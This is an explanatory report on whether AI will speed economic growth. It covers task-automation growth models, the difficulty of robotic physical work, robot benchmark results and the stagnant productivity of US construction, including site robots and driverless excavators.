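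All of these figures are minimums, so automation may have contributed a lot even under the halved measure. But the case for a large contribution depends on ChatGPT's estimates being roughly right. The choice of σ matters less. With σ at 0.1 and the original measure, the loss for private business is still at least 57 per cent.

### Simulating the future

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which leads to more new ideas. In one version, machines throughout the economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

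If historical patterns continue, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. In the computer version, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the date marks when the last weak links stop limiting growth. The computer version also begins with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the US average of the past 150 years, so its economy departs from the historical trend from the start.

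What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks, for which Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions:

- Machines eventually take over every task. Growth then explodes in both versions.
- The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth still explodes in the computer version, while on historical patterns it climbs extremely slowly towards 19 per cent a year.
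- People always keep 3 per cent of tasks. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year by judgement. Cost disease has then run its full course, and nearly all income goes to the work that people still do.

If historical patterns hold, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. Growth this century therefore depends little on whether some physical task resists automation forever, and far more on how fast machines take over the others.

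As a rule of thumb, growth in the model explodes if the rate at which people improve, plus the boost from concentrating them on fewer tasks, is more than the initial growth rate of total output, which is about 3 per cent. The ratio of that sum to initial growth is then above 1, and the feedback from ideas to automation and back is strong enough for an explosion. The ratio is (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or just under 1, in the historical version and about 2 in the computer version. The historical ratio is so close to 1 that small revisions can change whether growth eventually explodes. In January, when Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, they got a ratio of 1.4 and an eventual explosion.

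Projections for the nearer future change less from one draft to the next. Projected income in 2060, based on historical patterns, was 19 per cent above trend in the January draft, 13 per cent in the March draft and 15 per cent in Jones's May slides. Projected growth in 2040 under the fast version has changed more, rising from just under 10 per cent in March to 13 per cent in May.

### Scenarios to 2030

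A second model, which Jones co-wrote, produces much higher growth much sooner. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios to 2030. It was written for the Anthropic Institute, a research body of the AI company Anthropic. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

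| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 per cent a year. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do various cognitive tasks and how widely firms would use it. The median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

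Korinek and colleagues divide workers into cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers, and all others, such as builders and electricians. AI takes over or assists only the cognitive tasks. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. With σ at 0.5, physical work is therefore a weak link throughout. In the extreme scenario, this leaves wages outside the cognitive occupations 34 per cent higher than they would be without AI, and cognitive wages 11.5 per cent lower. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, partly because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician.

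Physical work also holds back research in this model. AI can do far more of the thinking behind new ideas, but research still includes physical tasks, so faster innovation adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year despite weak links because a large one-off gain is packed into a few years. This is evidence that a physical bottleneck need not prevent a boom. If physical tasks stayed as they are, however, that growth would fade once AI had finished taking over desk work.

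### How fast automation would have to be

Growth could last longer if machines kept taking over the slow tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek in which fast enough automation overcomes the bottlenecks. They assume that advances in one field of research help others and that ideas become harder to find over time.

Jones and Tonetti's equations give an idea of what "fast enough" means. If capital's share of income is steady and there is no growth from other sources, output per worker grows at about

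*p* + *x*/(1 − σ),

where *x* is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With *p* at 0.5 per cent and σ at 0.3, growth of 10 per cent a year requires machines to take over almost 7 per cent of the remaining tasks every year. That is about four times the historical rate in private business, and well above the 4 per cent or so in the computer industry. Growth of 30 per cent a year would require roughly a fifth of the remaining tasks every year.

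At 7 per cent a year, machines would take over half of the tasks people now do within about ten years. Many of those tasks are physical. If AI could do only the desk work, it would run out of tasks to automate and growth would slow again. The formula also assumes that displaced workers move immediately into the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone else. Where they can't, as in the scenarios to 2030, the same pace of automation produces less growth.

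### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Much of the disagreement about growth is therefore about *x*. Economists tend to start from its historical value. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as the latest form of an automation process that has been going on for at least 200 years.

Critics reply that earlier machines, such as the combine harvester, did one job each, so each newly automated task needed its own invention. A system that can learn many jobs could take them over together, and the historical rate would then be a poor guide to the future. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed this threshold about ten years ago, too recently to show in Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the industry. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest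 simulation. Coey's point that inventors aim at bottlenecks also implies that *x* should rise as the remaining tasks become more valuable.

Bayesian Investor's forecast of 30 per cent growth depends mostly on robots. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical person at physical work around the end of this decade, and interprets Jones and Tonetti's slower version as putting that in the 2040s or later. The main evidence is the growing length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research group METR. Extending that trend to physical work is conjecture, and the forecast fails without it.

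In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because new capabilities affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, about double the long-run US rate. In support, they point out that even Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. That is weak evidence against Bayesian Investor, however, because the blog's forecast depends on robots, which the model excludes.

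The economists have a stronger argument from history. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Jones's essay, emphasises that many of these technologies also automated parts of research. None of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next one. Critics can accept this history and still expect AI to have a different effect, because none of the earlier technologies could learn a new job.

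Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links, and he disagrees with the critics mainly about how long that will take. His example is the self-driving car. In 2005, driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the Pentagon's research agency, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Other physical jobs may each take as long if robots have to master them one at a time, but later jobs should take less time if what a robot learns in one carries over to the next.

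## Why physical work is harder to automate than desk work

Whether a robot that has mastered one job will learn the next one faster depends on why physical jobs are hard for machines. The second premise of the growth argument, that much physical work will stay with people for some time, depends on this too.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, arguing that a billion years of natural selection have made people so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he believed it feels hard only because people haven't mastered it yet.

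An ability's evolutionary age can't fully explain why it is hard to automate, as Erdil points out in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* (2024). Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. Erdil adds that the ability must also have mattered a great deal for survival. He argues that evolution can't have stored the skills themselves in the genome, because the connections in a brain hold about 250,000 times as much information as the genome does. People instead inherit a very efficient way of learning to see and move. Machines have no equivalent, so they need far more data to learn the same things. Erdil also suggests that people overlook how hard physical tasks are because they tend to judge a task by how much performance varies. Nearly everyone can carry a full cup across a room, whereas some mathematicians achieve ten times as much as others.

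In 2024 Erdil expected AI to take over much of mathematics and programming before it could replace car mechanics, plumbers or surgeons, and that order has held so far. His prediction is about jobs that require dexterity, which many in-person jobs don't. Pharmacists, for example, usually work in person, but little of their job requires unusual skill with their hands.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the rule. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites. The rule has also failed before. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines, until a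 breakthrough around 2012. These objections make the rule less reliable as a forecast, but today's robots still have limited dexterity.

In a numerical example, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as the same amount of cognitive work. If computing capacity grows by 22 per cent a year, machines take over the physical work about 80 years after the cognitive work. If capacity doubled every year, the delay would be 23 years. The assumed ten-million-fold gap is doubtful. Erdil estimates that the whole brain, including the parts that control movement, has about as much raw processing power as one H100, a widely used AI chip. If that is right, robots mainly lack good algorithms and data, and the delay could be much shorter.

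### From camera images to movements

Most factory robots repeat movements that a programmer wrote in advance. A robot control model chooses each movement from what the cameras show. The most common kind is a vision-language-action model, which learns from demonstrations in roughly this way:

1. A person steers a robot through a job by remote control. A computer records the camera images, the instruction and the robot's movements.
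2. Training adjusts the model until, given an image and an instruction, it produces numbers close to those in the recording.
3. In use, the model receives a new image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". It returns numbers for the gripper's next position and rotation, and for whether to open or close it.
4. The motors carry out the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle starts again.

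Google built the first such model, RT-2, in 2023 by taking a language model that could already interpret pictures and training it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*), which is too slow to save a slipping glass. Learning by imitation can also let small errors grow. If the gripper ends up a centimetre to the left of where the demonstrator would have put it, the next picture looks slightly different from anything in the training data, and the next movement may be worse.

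Since September 2026, general-purpose language models have also controlled robots directly. Toropov (2026), at the data company Toloka, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*. Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25 per cent of attempts at the easier test. Each attempt cost about $5, and Williams reports that the model pauses for seconds at a time before moving.

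### What makes physical work difficult

Small changes in a robot's surroundings or instructions can make it fail. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists some of these changes, including the camera angle, the height of the table and the wording of the instruction. They can occur in many combinations, so even an ordinary kitchen presents more situations than anyone can demonstrate to a robot. Unfamiliar objects are harder still. Every version of Google DeepMind's robot model tested in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) had low success rates with them.

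Some physical tasks tolerate more error than others. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but if it reaches for a glass with the same error, it misses. This is why navigation is far ahead of object handling, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). Delivery robots and self-driving cars already operate among the public, although Moravec named mobility as one of the things machines did badly.

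Some physical work is also hard to automate because it relies on touch. Someone peeling an orange feels the peel give way and eases off before breaking the fruit. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, which set its robots this task, says the task requires carefully balancing forces throughout. A camera often can't show how hard a finger is pressing, and the gripper may block its view of the point of contact.

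Training data are scarce because no collection of recorded hand movements is comparable in scale to the internet. Robot developers have to collect demonstrations themselves, often an hour at a time, and several are trying to replace them with recordings of people. Sunday Robotics trains its model without robot data, using recordings from people who do housework in sensor gloves, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Zheng, Niu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA used a single robot demonstration, plus 100 human demonstrations per object, to teach shirt folding to a robot already trained on towels. If such methods work widely, teaching robots new jobs will become cheaper.

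Robots also have to be safe near people. Someone can correct a chatbot's mistake afterwards, but a heavy arm that swings the wrong way may already have injured a person. The DeepMind researchers searched a simulator for potentially unsafe behaviour and reproduced some of it on real robots. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows items in warehouses, avoids the problem by working in an area without people.

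Finally, hardware runs down and wears out. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, and the gears and cables in a robot's hand loosen with use. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks. At a quarter of the worker's speed it would need about 24 weeks, and at a seventh about 42, not counting repairs. A robot that slow would have to survive most of a year of continuous work to recover its price.

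### Reliability over many steps

A video of a robot completing a job once shows that the job is possible, but an employer needs to know how often the robot will fail. Suppose that a job has 100 steps, that one failed step spoils it, and that each step succeeds or fails independently. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the job unaided 37 per cent of the time, and raising its success rate per step to 99.9 per cent increases that to 90 per cent.

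The sum changes if the robot can notice its mistakes and put them right. Let *c* be the share of errors that it catches and repairs. The chance that a step goes wrong for good falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), so the robot finishes with probability

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]¹⁰⁰.

| Success per step | Finishes with no recovery | Finishes if it repairs nine in ten errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 61% |
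| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.9% |

A robot that fixes nine in ten of its errors leaves as few uncorrected as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none. If it drops a towel and picks it up again, it loses only a few seconds. But some errors, such as cutting a pipe too short, can't be undone, and recovering from the others takes time, which is one reason robots are slow.

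People can also step in when a robot gets stuck. If a robot has a 99 per cent chance of completing each step unaided, it will need help once on average in a 100-step job, so one person could supervise several robots if each problem were quick to fix. The gain in output then depends on how often each robot needs help and how much work it does between interruptions.

### What the tests show

Few tests measure all of this, but *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) does. It tested four publicly available models on the same robot arm, which had to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. All four models had trained on the same set of about 13 hours of demonstrations, and the person running each trial did not know which model was in control. The analysis covers about 600 runs by the models and 396 by people operating the same arm remotely.

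In the launch results from PhAIL, a person moved 1,331 items an hour by hand and 330 when operating a robot arm remotely. The best model moved 64 items an hour with the arm. It finished about half of its items within the time limit and needed help every four minutes. If helping took a minute each time, one supervisor could manage about five arms, which together would move at most 320 items an hour, about a quarter of what the supervisor could move by hand.

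Success rose with the amount of training data. The models moved about 50 per cent of the spoons, for which they had nearly six hours of demonstrations, but only 27 per cent of the batteries, for which they had just over two hours. The test covered only four kinds of object, so the difference could partly reflect how easy each is to grip. Moving the camera so that one bin hid the other cut one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

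Newer models do better on a wider range of jobs. The table separates tests by outsiders from results that robot companies published about their own machines. The Ember-0 figure comes from 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), and the Robots' Last Exam figure comes from 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) gives the RoboDojo result, and Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the simulated humanoid. The companies' results come from 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) on Figure, Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) on Generalist, and Rivière and Denain on the other two.

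| Test | Task and trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| **By outsiders** | | |
| Ember-0, November 2026 | 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, 30 trials each | 41% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| RoboDojo, November 2026 | Its hardest tasks on real robots | About 10% (best language model) |
| Simulated humanoid, November 2026 | 10 household and light industrial tasks, 10 trials each | 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Robots' Last Exam, November 2026 | First 10 workplace scenes, such as making coffee | 0 for handling objects (GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) |
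| **By the companies** | | |
| Figure, September 2026 | Household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, 420 trials | 56% |
| Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | "Robot Olympics" tasks, such as using a key | About 52% on average |
| Generalist, April 2026 | A range of manual skills | 99% |
| Dyna Robotics, 2025 | Folding more than 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% |

Among the results described in full, the highest score is for a single repetitive job. Dyna's robot folded napkins at about 60 per cent of human speed without help, and a later commercial service folded more than 200,000 towels in three months. Warehouse robots that pick varied items also succeed over 99 per cent of the time, according to roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed. The low scores come from tests that change the task, the room or the objects.

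Figure's trial is the most informative of the company results. The robot had to complete the whole task for a trial to count as a success (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*), and the company had collected no data in the 30 homes beforehand. A version without Figure's general training on recordings of human behaviour succeeded only 9 per cent of the time, so what a robot learns in one place can carry over to another. But the robot with that training still failed at 44 per cent of its chores, so it needs someone at home.

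AI models are uneven at controlling a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But none of the models Artificial Analysis tested got any laundry into the washing machine, and they put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts.

Robots are also usually 3 to 10 times slower than people, according to Rivière and Denain, though a robot that works 20 hours a day makes up part of the difference. On the hardest RoboDojo tasks, the best language model takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each task it completes, enough money to pay a person $30 an hour for nearly four hours.

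Rivière and Denain assessed 11 industrial and household tasks in February 2026 and found that robots did only one commercially, picking items in warehouses. Robots did three more reasonably well in laboratories, including folding basic laundry. The other seven, including cooking simple meals and assembling flat-pack furniture, were further from being automated.

Progress since then has been fast. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6 per cent on Ember-0, and its successor reached 41.2 per cent two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground estimates that the leading model's odds of beating a fixed older rival have doubled every five weeks since September, compared with every five months over the previous two years. If the recent pace lasts another year, the best system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo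 tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace. The range is a better guide than either figure, because the faster trend rests on only three months and two models released eight days apart produced most of the gain.

Small tests also make robots hard to compare. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers and found that researchers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has about a one-in-five chance of completing 15 trials without a mistake. It would take about 3,000 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Public rankings have a further problem. One relies on volunteers to compare models, and some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

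### Control or hardware

Binder argues that robots lack adequate control, and that AI able to do all remote work would supply it. Since the late 1940s, people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. Binder reasons that if a person can do skilled work through such simple equipment, a capable AI could do the same, and that robot hands are already better than a hook.

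The prostheses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the wearer feels the pull of the cable through a shoulder harness and most wearers have a natural hand to help. Binder's premise also requires AI that can do everything people do remotely, including real-time control, and current models fall well short of that. A Princeton researcher whom Williams interviewed thinks Astra is too slow and too unresponsive to sudden changes to take over robotics. Others in the field expect that a single large model will eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

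Those who stress touch and hardware point to tasks where sight is not enough. Rivière and Denain quote the creator of the Robot Olympics, who called turning a key "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". Physical Intelligence's robot did it anyway, but at about a fifth of human speed and with no evidence that it could open an unfamiliar lock. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reports that Figure has added touch sensors and palm cameras to its robots and credits them with much of the robots' dexterity. Figure probably wouldn't have added these parts if it thought better software would make them unnecessary, though it may simply find them the quicker solution.

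PhAIL roughly separates the two explanations. People worked four times slower by remote control than with their bare hands, which shows how much the gripper and remote controls slow the work. Replacing the remote operator with the best model, while keeping the same arm and gripper, slowed the work by another factor of five. On this task, control and equipment matter about equally. An AI that only matched the remote operator would work at a quarter of the speed of bare hands, but running day and night, it would do about as much in a week as one full-time worker. An AI might be faster than the remote operator, since it wouldn't have to steer through a joystick or headset.

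Results from moving spoons between bins are weak evidence about plumbing, however. A stronger test would have skilled plumbers replace a corroded valve by controlling a robot remotely, with only the cameras and sensors that the AI uses. If they succeeded where the AI failed, better control would be enough. If they also failed, the robot would need better hands or senses, and repeating the test with touch feedback would show which. The test would also have to run for months, because a robot that can change one valve may wear out its hands before it has changed a thousand.

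## Construction, where every site is different

The growth argument assumes that people who do physical work produce only a little more each year, but in US construction output per worker has fallen. The economists Goolsbee and Syverson found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2022) that value added per construction worker, after inflation, was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Output per worker in the whole economy doubled over the same period. Until the late 1960s, construction productivity had grown faster than the economy's. A lack of equipment doesn't explain the change, because the industry's stock of machinery and other capital has grown slightly faster than the economy's since 1950.

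### Counting houses instead of dollars

Statisticians measure construction output by dividing the money builders earn by an index of construction prices. After 1970 that index rose by 5.5 per cent a year, compared with 3.4 per cent for prices in general. If statisticians had used the general index, construction productivity would have nearly kept up with the rest of the economy. The measured decline therefore depends on the construction index being right. If builders charged more because buildings were improving and the index missed it, productivity may not have fallen at all.

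Goolsbee and Syverson avoided the problem by counting homes. US firms completed 2.63 single-family houses per employee per year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. For flats, the figure fell from 10.6 to 10.0. Because houses got bigger, the floor area completed per employee rose, but only by about 0.5 per cent a year, a quarter of the rate of productivity growth in the wider economy. The employee counts appear to cover house-building firms but not the plumbers and electricians they hire, so they are only a rough guide to total labour.

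Daniel Garcia and Raven Molloy looked for quality improvements that the price index had missed, such as better insulation. *Five Decades of Decline*, a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that they found these amounted to at most 0.5 percentage points a year, plus some smaller errors. With all the corrections, construction productivity is roughly flat, and its growth still trails the next-slowest industry's by about a percentage point a year. "50 years of stagnation" is therefore a safer description than "a 40 per cent fall".

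Builders have also become worse at turning materials into buildings. Output per unit of purchased inputs rose until the late 1960s and then declined. Purchases from other firms fell from 60.5 per cent of the industry's revenue in the early 1950s to 48.9 per cent in the late 2010s, while labour's share grew from 33.6 to 41.9 per cent. If factories had been taking over work from building sites, the share spent on purchases should have grown. But purchases also include subcontracted labour, so part of the drop may reflect less subcontracting.

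Goolsbee and Syverson found that US states with more productive builders did not gain a larger share of the country's construction between 1972 and 2017, and may have lost some. Chicago Booth's *US Construction Has a Productivity Problem* names Alaska, Michigan and California among the productive states that did not gain share. In many industries, efficient producers take business from the others. Construction differs partly because a builder in Michigan can't ship houses to Arkansas the way a carmaker can ship cars.

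### What slow construction has cost

Construction accounts for only about 4 per cent of GDP, but its total sales, including the materials it buys, equal about 9 per cent. A 1 per cent gain in builders' efficiency therefore raises total economic output by about 0.09 per cent. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that if construction productivity had grown by 1 per cent a year since 1970 instead of falling by 1 per cent, US output per worker would now be about 10 per cent higher. Estimates that also account for other industries' need for buildings are larger. In a 2022 paper cited by the Richmond Fed, Foerster and colleagues attribute about a third of the post-war decline in trend GDP growth to construction alone.

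The same figures give a rough check on how essential construction is. Between 1970 and 2020, construction prices rose about 2.7 times relative to prices in general, yet construction's share of GDP showed no long-run trend. If price alone had determined demand, the elasticity of substitution between construction and everything else would have been close to 1, because people bought proportionately less construction as it became more expensive. Population growth and interest rates also affected demand, so the figures don't measure the elasticity, but they are mild evidence against the very low values at which a slow sector limits the growth of the whole economy.

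The US record is worse than most, though slow growth is common. Construction productivity fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries for which the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has figures. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4 per cent a year, compared with 1.6 per cent for their whole economies. Results also vary by type of building. Sveikauskas and colleagues, whose work Goolsbee and Syverson review, made separate price indexes for particular kinds of US construction and found smaller productivity declines than in the industry as a whole, and modest growth in some cases.

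### Why building resists repetition

Construction crews move around a building as they work, then go to another site with different soil, different drains and often a different design. A carpenter who finds a quicker way to fit an awkward staircase may never fit another like it. In a car factory, by contrast, the cars move past workers who each repeat one operation with their tools in reach, so an engineer who cuts ten seconds from that operation saves ten seconds on every car.

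Differences between sites explain why construction is less productive than manufacturing, but not why it stopped improving, since sites differed just as much in 1950. After the Second World War, some American builders used methods close to those of a factory. At Levittown, on Long Island, Levitt & Sons split house-building into about two dozen steps and sent each crew down the street to do its one step on house after house. At its peak, the firm finished about 30 houses a day. This was possible because it had permission to build thousands of nearly identical houses side by side on flat land.

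Such permission later became harder to get. In a 2024 paper that the Richmond Fed summarises, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues trace the number of homes started per US construction worker back to 1900. The number showed no clear trend before 1940, rose rapidly after the war and fell sharply after 1970, roughly when American towns began to restrict building more tightly. They argue that large projects are harder to get approved than small ones, so developers propose small ones and building firms stay small. A firm that builds five houses a year has little reason to invest in a new method.

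Places with stricter rules have smaller and less productive building firms. D'Amico and colleagues estimate that productivity would be 60 per cent higher if building firms were as large as manufacturers. On the official figures, even that would only return the industry to about its 1970 level. The timing is also weak evidence by itself, because much else changed around 1970. Construction has also been slow in countries with quite different planning laws. Land-use rules are probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

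Fragmented contracting gives builders another reason not to speed up. A main contractor hires separate firms for the foundations, wiring, plumbing and plastering, and the firm that pays for a faster method may get little of the benefit. If the electricians finish two days early, the plasterers still arrive on the agreed date. This keeps productivity low, but there is little sign that it caused the decline, because subcontracting counts as a purchase from another firm and those purchases have shrunk as a share of revenue.

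### Prefabrication and Katerra

Prefabrication moves work from the changing site into a factory. Katerra, a Californian company founded in 2015, raised about $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank, to make walls and floors in its own factories and put up the buildings itself. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2021. Katerra was in trouble before the pandemic delayed its projects and before one of its lenders, Greensill Capital, collapsed that spring. It had built factories before settling on a standard product, and it bought ordinary contractors to bring in orders, so the factories had to serve many different designs.

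The company also took on a risk that most builders avoid. Demand for new buildings rises and falls sharply, and the owner of a factory has to keep paying for it during a slump. A contractor who rents machines and hires subcontractors can cut costs instead.

Factory building can work when the product is standard. US manufactured homes, formerly called mobile homes, follow a single national code and sell for roughly half as much per square foot as houses built on site, not counting land. Some of the difference is because the homes are simpler, but the code also lets one factory sell the same model in many towns. Zoning rules keep the homes out of many other towns. Even a house finished in the factory needs people to prepare the ground and connect the water, drains and electricity.

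### Robots on the site

Other inventors have tried to automate work on the site itself, usually one step at a time. The table shows what several of these machines have done and what they leave to people. The bricklaying results come from Sorensen, vom Hofe and Fitzek's *Towards Autonomous Bricklaying Using Boston Dynamics Spot* (2026), which also reviews earlier machines. The drywall result comes from *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025), and the humanoid result comes from Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues' *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026).

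| Machine | Output | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|
| SAM100, a commercial bricklaying machine | High on well-organised sites | A crew supervises it, supplies it and finishes the joints |
| Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm | 14 wooden blocks in about 12 minutes | Stacking the supply, showing it the route, all mortar work |
| Drywall robot | About 78% success at screwing boards to a ceiling in first tests | Correcting failures, filling and sanding |
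| Humanoid under remote control | Carried a trowel 4 metres in 72 seconds, against 4 by hand | One operator controls every movement |
| Bedrock excavators, 2025 | More than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock | Supervising the machines, driving the trucks |
| Bedrock excavators, since August 2026 | Digging with nobody in the cab | Planning, fine digging, help when a machine gets stuck |

Spot placed about 70 blocks an hour, roughly a bricklayer's pace, but the blocks were wooden, weighed about half a kilogram and needed no mortar. The robot spent 63 per cent of its time walking between the supply and the wall. It usually placed blocks within 10 millimetres of the target, but made a few much larger errors higher up the wall, which a bricklayer would have had to correct.

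Robots that mark out walls have found customers more easily. Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter, for example, drives over a bare concrete floor and prints the positions of walls from a digital drawing. The floor is flat and the drawing contains every measurement, so the machine has little to interpret. Someone still has to clear the floor and set up the machine, and the people who build the walls work no faster, although they may make fewer mistakes.

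A person controlled the robot in the humanoid test, so the delay came from the robot's body and controls rather than from weak AI. The robot took 149 seconds to paint a sheet of paper, compared with 47 by hand, and failed in two in ten attempts, mostly because it lost its grip on the roller. Its motors also overheated in long sessions. According to *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026), no humanoid robots are yet at work on building sites. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that a site can gain new rooms or floors within days, which is a further problem for a machine that relies on a stored map.

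### Excavators without drivers

Earthmoving is further ahead than any of these. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company co-founded by former engineers from the self-driving car firm Waymo, fits cameras, other sensors and computers to ordinary excavators. In 2025 its machines loaded human-driven trucks at a 130-acre factory site, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. Its excavators began paid digging with nobody in the cab in mid-August 2026, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026).

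Bedrock's first projects include a water treatment plant in Nevada and a 1.2-million-cubic-yard job with the contractor Zachry. The company's chief technology officer told Oitzman for *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (2026) that the machines clear ground, move earth from high spots to low ones and make the rough cuts for foundations. A site manager sets the plan, and a machine that stops making progress signals for help. This is harder than driving along a road, because each scoop changes the ground the machine has to work on next. But a rough cut tolerates larger errors than a door frame, and a large earthworks site involves repeating the same action thousands of times in one place, which is unusual in construction.

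The volumes don't show whether the excavators dig as fast as a skilled operator, though the machines could make up for a slower pace by working at night. There are still few of them. Bedrock's chief executive hopes to have at least 100 in commercial use by 2027, according to O'Shei's *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware* (2026). Several hundred thousand people operate construction equipment in the US, so even 1,000 machines running two shifts a day would do the work of well under one per cent of them.

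### Data centres and the shortage of electricians

While robots take over some of the digging, AI is increasing the demand for workers in the later stages of construction. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* estimates that a 250,000-square-foot data centre takes about 1,500 skilled tradespeople to build. An electrical contractor in Abilene, Texas, told CNBC that data centres pay at least three times what he can offer and that another local firm lost 42 workers in a day, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). That is one man's account, but Oxford Economics also cites reports of specialised workers doubling their pay by moving to data centres.

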